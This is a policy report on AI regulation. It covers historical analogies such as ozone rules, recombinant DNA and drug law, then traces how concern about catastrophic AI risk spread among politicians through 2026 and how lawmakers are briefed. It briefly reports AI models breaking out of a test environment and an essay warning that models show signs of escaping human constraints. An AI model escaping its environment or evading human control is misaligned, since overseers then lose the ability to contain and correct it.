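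Regulation and the development of substitutes can reinforce each other. DuPont identified a substitute for its main CFC in 1976 and patented a way to make the substitute in 1980, while the industry faced the threat of regulation. Pielke argues that the prospect of rules gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and that the substitutes then made stricter rules politically easier.

AI fits this pattern badly because general-purpose models have no substitute. Governments could still begin with uses that few people would miss, such as making fake sexual images of real people. Companies can also sell access to a model without publishing its weights, which serves many of the same customers. But a rival that wants the most capable model will not accept a weaker one.

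Scientists controlled recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume safely, and the National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in June 1976. Most of the laboratories depended on the institutes' grants, so they had to follow the guidelines. Private companies did not, but they did little of the research at that stage.

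In AI, by contrast, companies do most of the frontier work with investors' money, so a public funder has little to withhold. A researcher who refuses to run an experiment can expect the company or a competitor to find someone else to run it. Biologists in 1974 also gave up much less by waiting than AI companies would, since few of them had a product to sell.

A visible disaster mattered most for medicines. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without testing it on animals. It killed more than 100 people. Selling an unsafe medicine was legal, but inspectors could seize this one because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed a new drug law the following year, but officials had been asking for one since 1933, and much of it was already drafted.

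Governments began acting to protect the ozone layer before the ozone hole was announced, though people often give the hole too much credit for the action. British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, seven years after the American aerosol ban and two months after governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention, the framework for the later protocol. The hole may have helped negotiators reach the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but they were at work before the announcement. Voters were not demanding a treaty either. Pielke reports a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone 14th among 28 environmental problems.

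AI has had alarming incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, but none that the public would compare to the poisonings of 1937.

The fast rules also had the advantage of coming from agencies that already existed. The US Food and Drug Administration had inspectors in the field in 1937, the National Institutes of Health was already giving out grants, and three established agencies issued the aerosol ban. All three rules were also national. The EU, by contrast, had to create an office to supervise general-purpose AI models. Other governments could perhaps save years by giving AI duties to an existing regulator, if one has the necessary skills.

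### How long do treaties take?

No treaty in the table came within a decade of the warning. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, studied ten arms control treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. Most such treaties take decades to make. Officials and outside specialists work on definitions and inspection methods for years, often in private, and then wait for a time when the leading states all see an advantage in signing. Trust between the states helps but isn't essential.

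International agreements take effect fairly quickly once adopted. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers 21 agreements that were not mainly about intellectual property. Half took effect within about 1.9 years of adoption, although a few slow ones raise the average to 3.4 years. Preparation usually takes longer. IDDRI's *What international environmental negotiations reveal about the state of the world* notes that governments spent more than ten years on preliminary discussions about wildlife in the high seas.

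The ozone negotiations were quick by this standard. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the UN's environment programme set up a group in 1981 to draft a convention. Governments agreed on the convention four years later and on the protocol two years after that, partly because they asked for little at first. The convention obliged countries to cooperate on research and to adopt policies in general terms, and Andersen and colleagues call the protocol's first controls "meagre". Governments then tightened the protocol repeatedly, and by 2017 they had phased out 99% of the chemicals it controls.

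Starting with a weak treaty and strengthening it later is a sensible way to deal with damage that builds up gradually. CFCs thin the ozone layer over decades, so a weak limit in 1987 and a strict one in the 1990s still prevented most of the harm. The same approach would do nothing about a single dangerous release that happened while the treaty was still weak.

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. A study reported by Democracy Without Borders found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement is the only design choice likely to make treaties work better. An AI treaty that only states good intentions might be quick to negotiate but achieve little.

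International enforcement of nuclear controls developed slowly. The UN commission of 1946 failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it took on its main inspection role only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recounts. Many proposals for an international AI body use the agency as a model. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), critics reply that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that AI develops too fast for such an institution.

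Bennett's findings give the critics some support. Arms control has succeeded with weapons that armies no longer much needed, and has had mixed results with complex technologies that have both civilian and military uses. AI belongs to the second group. Bennett also chose the ten treaties partly for their good records on ratification, compliance and reducing harm, so the typical attempt probably goes worse.

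### How the agency chose its histories

For the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards for which there was enough information to judge how governments had dealt with them. In all 14 cases, people had at first treated something harmful as safe. Most of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

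The agency was open about this. It invited industry representatives to suggest cases where governments had acted on a warning that turned out to be wrong, but found none of the suggestions sound enough to publish. The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and other cases. Its editors took advice from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health scientists whose founders included Irving Selikoff, who did some of the most important research on asbestos disease.

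The histories are written by people who know their subjects extremely well, and they are good evidence about how delay happens. They can't show how often it happens, because people rarely write case studies about warnings that proved unfounded.

### The search for false alarms

To fill this gap, the 2013 volume included a chapter on government action against risks that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They compared each claim with the findings of international scientific panels, or with national reviews or journal articles where no panel had reported.

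A case counted as a false alarm only if authorities had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. Four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
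| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study shows that critics of regulation had used many bad examples, but four false alarms in 88 cases is a poor guide to how often governments get it wrong. If only cases settled as "real risk" or "false alarm" count, the share of false alarms rises from about one in 22 to one in eight. It would rise much further if many of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless.

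The definition also leaves out some harm that false alarms cause. No government restricted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, so the scare about autism doesn't count, although it led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria label some highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a statistical association as proof of a cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

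A different starting list gives a very different result. The sociologist Alan Mazur examined 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed without knowing how they would turn out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Mazur counted alarms whether or not a government acted on them, so the figures don't contradict Hansen and Tickner's. But a minister who hears a new warning knows about as little about how it will turn out as someone reading that list in 1971 did, and a substantial share of those alarms were wrong.

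Mazur also found that a warning was more likely to be right if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. This test is hard to apply to AI, because many of the warnings are forecasts about systems that don't yet exist, and ordinary research can't settle them the way it settled whether a chemical caused cancer.

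Of the four false alarms, the American swine flu programme of 1976 did the most damage. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. Others privately rejected the idea because distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly discussed it. Storing the vaccine would have kept the decision correctable in Collingridge's sense, but the delay would have done terrible harm if the epidemic had come.

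Two of Hansen and Tickner's own examples are evidence against their suggestion that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977 and dropped it only in 2000. These mistakes were reversible and did little damage, but they lasted 15 and 23 years, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

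Even the recombinant DNA guidelines, usually remembered as a triumph of foresight, might have been a response to a false alarm. The feared accidents did not happen, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules within three years. The guidelines aren't among the 88 cases, perhaps because they imposed so little burden that few critics complained. The 1938 medicines law is harder to judge because nobody can identify the patients who died when safety tests delayed a useful drug, whereas the people killed by the elixir could be counted. To estimate fairly how long governments usually wait, and how often they should have waited longer, researchers would need a full list of warnings from one period and would have to follow each to its outcome. Mazur came closest but checked only whether the warnings were right, not how long governments took to respond.

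## How has concern about AI risk spread among influential people?

The worry that AI could cause a catastrophe began with a small group of researchers and philosophers. It reached famous scientists and technology billionaires in 2014, heads of government in 2023 and a large minority of the US Congress in 2026. But several governments turned away from the subject in early 2025, and some of the most powerful people in Washington still reject the warnings.

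### A question from 2013

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He asked whether the world's elites, the people who make the big decisions in governments and companies, would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special effort by groups like the institute.

Muehlhauser described, without endorsing, a hopeful argument that came mostly from the researcher Carl Shulman. It holds that AI will probably give visible signs before it reaches human level, because performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly, and that leaders who see the signs will take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. It also holds that those measures will be good enough, partly because leaders can find the best experts with rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes.

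Muehlhauser doubted all of this. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. He also thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that they had recently mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. Even if they did act on AI, he thought their measures would probably fall short.

In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser provisionally answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected governments to become more concerned as it became fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that human-level AI was coming. The cryptographer Wei Dai predicted a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" that would probably come too late. The economist James Miller thought rival countries might race even if they understood the danger, because each would gain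 by going fast if the other held back.

Muehlhauser's team happened to find these quotations, mostly from people they knew, so the quotations are weak evidence of what experts in general believed. But they have proved quite accurate. The signs have been visible for years, as Christiano expected, and people now disagree mostly about whether leaders will act on them and whether their actions will be enough.

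### From a book to a summit

Concern about AI risk first spread among prominent people in 2014. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Elon Musk recommended the book and later compared building AI to "summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought AI researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people signed the resulting open letter, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research.

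This wave of concern changed what researchers could respectably study, but it produced no laws, and hardly anyone involved was asking for them. It also led some people to build AI themselves. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, saying they wanted to make sure advanced AI benefited everybody. OpenAI added another competitor to the race that many people concerned about AI risk feared.

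ChatGPT set off the second wave. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading company did. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It included no specific demands, which made it easier to sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

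That November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. In 2024, party leaders in the US House of Representatives appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force. All 24 supported its 85 recommendations, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Don Beyer, a Democrat who took part, remembers "a real bipartisan push to do something".

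### The turn away from safety

The push didn't last after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. At the next big AI summit, in Paris that February, Vice President Vance said the subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". By early summer, House Republicans had passed a plan to block most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate later rejected it almost unanimously.

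The House Select Committee on the CCP then held a hearing that surprised people who follow the subject. The committee deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and its Republican chairman opened as expected, calling AI the space race of the century and asking whether free or authoritarian nations would lead it (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). But Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which people fight machines that have escaped human control. He announced a bill on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe".

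One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that America was in two races. One was with China, for economic and military advantage. The other was towards *superintelligence*, or AI far beyond human ability, and there he said humanity was racing against time. He also brought up "summoning the demon", Musk's phrase from 11 years before.

The committee members' questions were more striking than the speeches. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the newsletter Transformer, lists several. Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research. Democrat Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

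The analyst Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most AGI-serious discussion Congress had ever held. *congress asks better questions* quotes his comment and also criticizes an obsession with beating China. Transformer admitted that its optimism might be wishful thinking, since people had said similar things in spring 2023. Some of the interest did last. In July 2026, Moran co-sponsored a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. The committee held another hearing in September 2026, this time on whether a binding agreement with China could deal with catastrophic AI risks, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Ro Khanna, by then the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to three Chinese AI companies that neither country wins "if humans lose control of this technology".

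### How the concern spread in 2026

Concern in Congress grew again in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was too dangerous for general release. A House subcommittee happened to hold a roundtable on AI that month. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on Representative Dave Min's website, reports that Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. Another Republican asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

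The subject also reached institutions with no connection to Silicon Valley. In May the Pope addressed AI in an encyclical, one of the most formal kinds of letter a pope can write. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that the best models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay does not set policy, but the journal's editors are unlikely to have printed such a warning casually.

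On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

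Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also quotes Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asking for a special session on AI. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* (The Straits Times) reports that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff at the same companies, and included members who seldom speak about AI.

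### Why some warnings reach politicians

Most politicians can't judge a technical argument about AI, so they judge the person who makes it. Sanders acknowledged this in a Senate speech on 2 December. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, then quoted Hinton, Bengio, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Hinton won a Nobel prize in 2024, so this is close to the rule of thumb in the hopeful argument of 2013. The trusted person doesn't have to be a scientist. Magaziner first took AI seriously in 2023, when Nancy Pelosi, who had just stepped down as leader of the House Democrats, told him it was the most important issue Congress would face.

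The weakness of relying on trusted names is that a politician can choose which ones to trust. Many qualified people think extinction is very unlikely, and a senator who wanted to reassure the public could cite only them. A list of famous people who worry about AI shows that the concern is respectable, but it can't show what share of experts hold it.

Warnings from insiders have a different appeal because employees have seen things that outsiders haven't, and those who resign give something up to speak. Coxon left Anthropic after four months and forfeited his shares. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". Some must have heard from one before, since Congress has taken testimony from AI scientists since at least 2023, but few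 of those hearings reached members outside the committee.

The sacrifice shows that Coxon was sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that he was right. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. So the bluntness that helped Coxon's message reach millions of people also put off some listeners on Capitol Hill.

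A third route is direct contact with a capable model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought researchers from 14 universities to a House office building, where congressional staff could try tools that designed viruses and faked people's voices. The group was confident that the event would help pass legislation, but it offered no evidence that anyone changed their mind. The only member of Congress it named, Bill Foster, is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s and was already worried, so his concern is weak evidence that the event worked.

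Repetition probably matters as much as any of these. A politician can ignore a single warning more easily than the same warning from a colleague, a scientist, a bishop and a voter in the same month. In September 2026 two current Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon within days. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Then Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies agreed.

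Repeated warnings are good evidence only if the people giving them reached their views independently. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all worked at the same company, and many of the people in this history know one another. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about extinction, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon says the decision to leave was his own. Coordination would not make the warning false, but three coordinated warnings would be weaker evidence than three independent ones. It is much harder to attribute the warnings from Sanders, Luna, the Pope and *Qiushi* to one campaign, although they too may have relied on the same few scientists.

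### Counting the worried members of Congress

Several people have tried to count how many members of Congress take AI risks seriously. Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) used one AI model to search the web for every member's statements on AI and another to score them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. It found about 20 members who took AGI seriously. Roe checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but described the scores as noisy.

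By the middle of the year, a tracker run by Beall's group, the AI Policy Network, listed 40 members of Congress (about 7%) who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Anthropic's Claude first graded every member, and Amram then checked nearly all of the senators' grades but fewer of the representatives'.

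| Count | Date | What qualified a member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January 2026 | Statements that take AGI seriously | About 20 (4%) |
| AI Policy Network | Mid-2026 | Public discussion of AGI or loss of control | 40 (7%) |
| Amram | November 2026 | Statements that take catastrophic risk seriously | 162 (30%) |

These three figures should not be treated as a single trend, because they measure different things and the last covers a newly elected Congress. Amram might count a member who worries about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, even if that member has never mentioned AGI. Some of the increase must be real, given how many members spoke up in September, but measuring how much would require applying one method to both dates.

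The tracker's supporters also say that its count has doubled about every 5.5 months, from a handful of members in early 2023. That doesn't fit their own figures. If a handful means five, the rise to 40 is three doublings in about 41 months, or one every 14 months. If it means three, the doubling time is still about 11 months. Doubling every 5.5 months would have multiplied the count by about 175, so a count of 40 now would imply a starting count of less than one. The count may have doubled that fast recently, but it did not over the whole period, and the 5.5-month figure is not a sound basis for forecasts.

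All these counts rely on public statements, which are a poor guide to belief. NOTUS found this in June 2026 when it classified members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. It first classed Dave Min as critical because he had told the April roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands". After NOTUS wrote to his office, Min sent a more balanced statement, and NOTUS moved him to mixed. In all, it moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group. Statements may be an even worse guide to votes, since a member can express concern about a danger and still object to every bill that addresses it.

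### Silence, China and disbelief

Many members of Congress have said almost nothing about AI. Roe found no substantial quotations from 151 of them, more than a quarter of the total, and NOTUS found enough material to classify only 256. In the first half of 2026, a typical legislator had no known position on AI. That doesn't mean the silent members were opposed, and some have surely said something since.

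People can take powerful AI seriously without worrying about losing control of it. Of the 21 members Roe named, seven cared mainly or only about China developing it first. For them, a more alarming forecast of what AI will do is a reason to build it faster, so trying to win them over by stressing how powerful AI will become may backfire.

Members' views on AI now divide more by party than they did. Of the members NOTUS could classify, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in either party held the other party's usual view. These figures cover attitudes to AI as a whole, including jobs and data centres, so they probably overstate the split over catastrophic risk. Roe saw no clear party divide over who took AGI seriously, though most of the members with the strongest fears for humanity were Democrats.

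Some Republicans think the warnings are a business tactic. Cruz said in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) that the big companies appeared to want regulation that would shut out competitors. Senator Rick Scott made the same point, and added that nobody with a family should be building something that will kill them. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can bear the cost of rules that would ruin a small one. It is a weaker explanation for warnings from people who gain nothing from regulation, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023, or a researcher who gives up shares. Cruz's own position is unclear, since two weeks earlier he had called AI's dangers "scary stuff" on television and backed work on a bill about catastrophic risks.

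President Trump is the most important sceptic. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports. He presents AI mainly as a race that America has to win, but his administration set up a voluntary security review for new models in August, and he has said he favours shutdown switches.

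### When does concern become enough for action?

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed the term *risk awareness moment*. It means a point after which an audience is so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Extreme measures are those that people previously thought unthinkable, such as a ban on superintelligence, or that are very burdensome, such as monitoring what every large data centre is used for.

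The term doesn't specify what causes the worry, which could be an accident, a film, a book or years of small news stories. The change could be sudden or gradual. The term also applies to one audience at a time. Company leaders might reach such a moment years before legislators do, and an agreement between companies might only require that their leaders have reached it. An audience can also become worried about the wrong thing. Public horror at a malfunctioning weapon could lead to strict rules for weapons but none for the systems that pose the greater danger.

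Guest gave three reasons why even people who fully understand the risks may fail to reduce them. They may be unable to put good enough measures in place in time. They may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risks. Or they may fail to reach an agreement with others whose cooperation they need, for example because two countries don't trust each other to keep their word.

Congress ran into all three in September 2026. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections. Solender reported that some members privately objected even to a widely supported proposal for a special AI committee, because it might clash with existing committees. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, had already told NOTUS that AI offered a "quantum leap in the quality of life" and that government should stay out of its way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used the race that Miller feared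 as an argument against emergency regulation, warning that if Congress rushed into it, "we will lose the race to China".

Guest's reasons depend on the people in charge already being convinced, and in Washington many of them aren't. Ordinary members of Congress may have had something like a risk awareness moment that September, since a senator could announce a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which had been unthinkable before, but the leaders who decide which bills get a vote did not. Johnson planned a vote that month only on a narrow bill about data centres.

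That will partly change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, has promised to make AI a priority. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no agreement in early December on what a law should contain, or even on whether it should override state rules. The 42 senators and 120 representatives in Amram's count are also short of a majority in both chambers, and overriding a presidential veto would take about 67 senators and 290 representatives. A bill could still pass with votes from members who care more about children's safety or electricity prices than about extinction, but its sponsors would have to write it partly to address those concerns.

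## Does that concern make it possible to educate decision-makers?

Concern helps campaigners get politicians to listen, and about a third of the British lawmakers that one group briefed later supported its campaign in public. There is much less evidence that briefings lead to laws. To pass a law, a worried politician also needs a workable proposal and colleagues willing to vote for it, and these seldom coincide for long.

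### How a policy window opens

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account of this problem in 1984. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes his model as three partly independent streams of activity. In the *problem stream*, people come to see some condition as a problem the government should deal with, often because of a striking event or a worrying statistic. In the *policy stream*, specialists little known to the public develop proposals and drop those that are unworkable, too expensive or contrary to widely held values. The *political stream* consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the government.

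A *policy window* is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Somebody still has to connect the three. Political scientists call the people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*, and they may be campaigners, officials, academics or legislators.

Concern mainly affects the problem stream, so it can't open a window without the policy and political streams. The US Congress could pass the 1938 medicines law within a year of the elixir poisonings because officials had already drafted much of it. The March 2023 open letter on AI got enormous publicity, but no government had a ready means of enforcing the proposed pause.

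### What American officials did with early warnings

Schiff studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government listed as central to its AI strategy, looking for signs of Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings and of more everyday worries about bias and privacy. Across about 2,300 pages, Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned.

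Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12, although almost as many documents discussed ethics (57) as innovation (59). The "problem" that officials raised most often was how to obtain AI's benefits. About 96% of the events they cited were matters such as technical advances and military rivalry, and very few were scandals or accidents. The documents hardly mentioned Hawking's and Musk's fears.

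The proposed solutions were just as conventional. Four kinds made up 53% of the total: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and wider use of AI; access to data; and training for workers. Officials had clearly heard the ethical concerns, but they tended to confine them to introductions and mission statements.

Schiff suggests three reasons. Some ideas, such as strict precautionary regulation or an attack on structural inequality, went further than American policymakers would accept. Others lacked an agreed method. The government's standards agency, for example, found broad agreement that ethics should shape technical standards for AI, but no clear view of how. Agencies also kept to familiar work. The road safety agency knows how to deal with dangerous self-driving cars but has no tools for reducing inequality. The first two are failures in Kingdon's policy stream that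 more concern would not have fixed.

Schiff alone labelled the paragraphs, so another researcher might have sorted some of them differently. Most of the documents also came from the executive branch, which may pay less attention to scandals than elected politicians do. A second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. Congress tended to follow when the public talked more about AI in general or about its economic side, but not when the public talked more about ethics. Schiff warns that this kind of analysis can only suggest cause and effect, and the data in both studies end before ChatGPT's release.

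### Forums, briefings and courses

The largest effort to educate American legislators came in autumn 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums. More than 150 company heads, researchers, union leaders and campaigners talked to senators, mostly behind closed doors. Senators learned a good deal, but the roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 left the hardest part of the policy stream, writing the bills, to Senate committees. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

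ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with extinction from AI, tried smaller meetings that ended with a specific request. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third came from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

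About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as helping with a speech. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would step in. Few of them had anyone to ask, because a member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems.

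García Martínez learned that listeners would ask for proof if a campaigner opened with the claim that AI could cause extinction. It worked better to hand politicians the one-sentence 2023 statement on that risk and let them read which scientists and company heads had signed it. García Martínez then explained why the signatories were worried, starting with the fact that engineers train AI systems rather than write their abilities line by line.

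One in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported the campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most powerful systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would put their name to such strong wording. This is the best result of any of these education efforts, and it suggests that ignorance had been an obstacle for some of the supporters.

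It is still one group's account of its own work. The politicians had all agreed to a meeting, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have changed their minds anyway as AI improved. Supporting a statement is also a much smaller commitment than voting for what ControlAI wants. Its proposals include licences for training large models, tracking of the hardware, and a regulator that could prohibit superintelligence, according to the discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, where García Martínez posts as leticiagarcia. Party made surprisingly little difference in the meetings, and a politician's earlier experience of technology or regulation mattered more.

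ControlAI has since taken the method to Canada. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) reports that one employee working alone persuaded a cross-party group of members of Parliament to sign the campaign's statement and set off a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Hearings go further than signatures because they put witnesses on the record and oblige some members to prepare questions.

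Courses and fellowships take longer but may do more to ease the staff shortage. Fellowships such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service pay for people with technical knowledge to work inside government offices, where they can answer questions every day. ML4Good, a programme that Segerie founded, has run more than 20 short training camps in ten countries. About 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in AI safety or governance, some of them at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Many probably applied because they already wanted such a career, so not all 150 can be attributed to the camps.

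### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie thinks the field should do far more to educate decision-makers. He heads CeSIA, a French think tank whose work is briefing policymakers, so he tells readers to discount his argument.

Segerie starts with safety measures that people already know how to carry out. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended this for years and the US government's AI plan mentions it, but it was still not compulsory in mid-2026. The highest-scoring AI company got only 35% on one group's rating of risk management, and a company that copied every good practice found at any of its rivals would have got 59%. Segerie argues that if governments are not enforcing the measures they already have, convincing another minister will do more good than devising another clever proposal.

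He describes how a policymaker becomes convinced as a series of levels.

| Level | The policymaker ... |
|---|---|
| 0 | knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| 1 | is convinced that AI poses an existential risk |
| 2 | actively works to reduce the risk |
| 3 | does so even alone or at some political cost |

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached Level 0, and he puts about three members of the US Congress at Level 3. A reader pointed out that the steps are uneven and proposed an eight-step ladder, which separates politicians who worry in private from those who say so in public. Segerie agreed that it was better. It would also be easier to use, because an outsider can check whether a politician has made a speech but not what they believe.

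Segerie estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people worldwide most need to climb the ladder. About 100 of them set the direction, and the rest are the advisers, officials, think-tank staff and journalists around them. He thinks campaigners can't reach a president directly, and that a president's views mostly reflect those of the people nearby. He suspects most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

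Research on legislatures gives some support to the idea of targeting a small group. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, colleagues who usually sponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Lawmakers seem to follow whichever colleague knows most, so a campaigner who educates one respected member may reach several more. However, the research did not cover presidents or ministers, and Segerie's figure of 100 to 1,000 is a guess.

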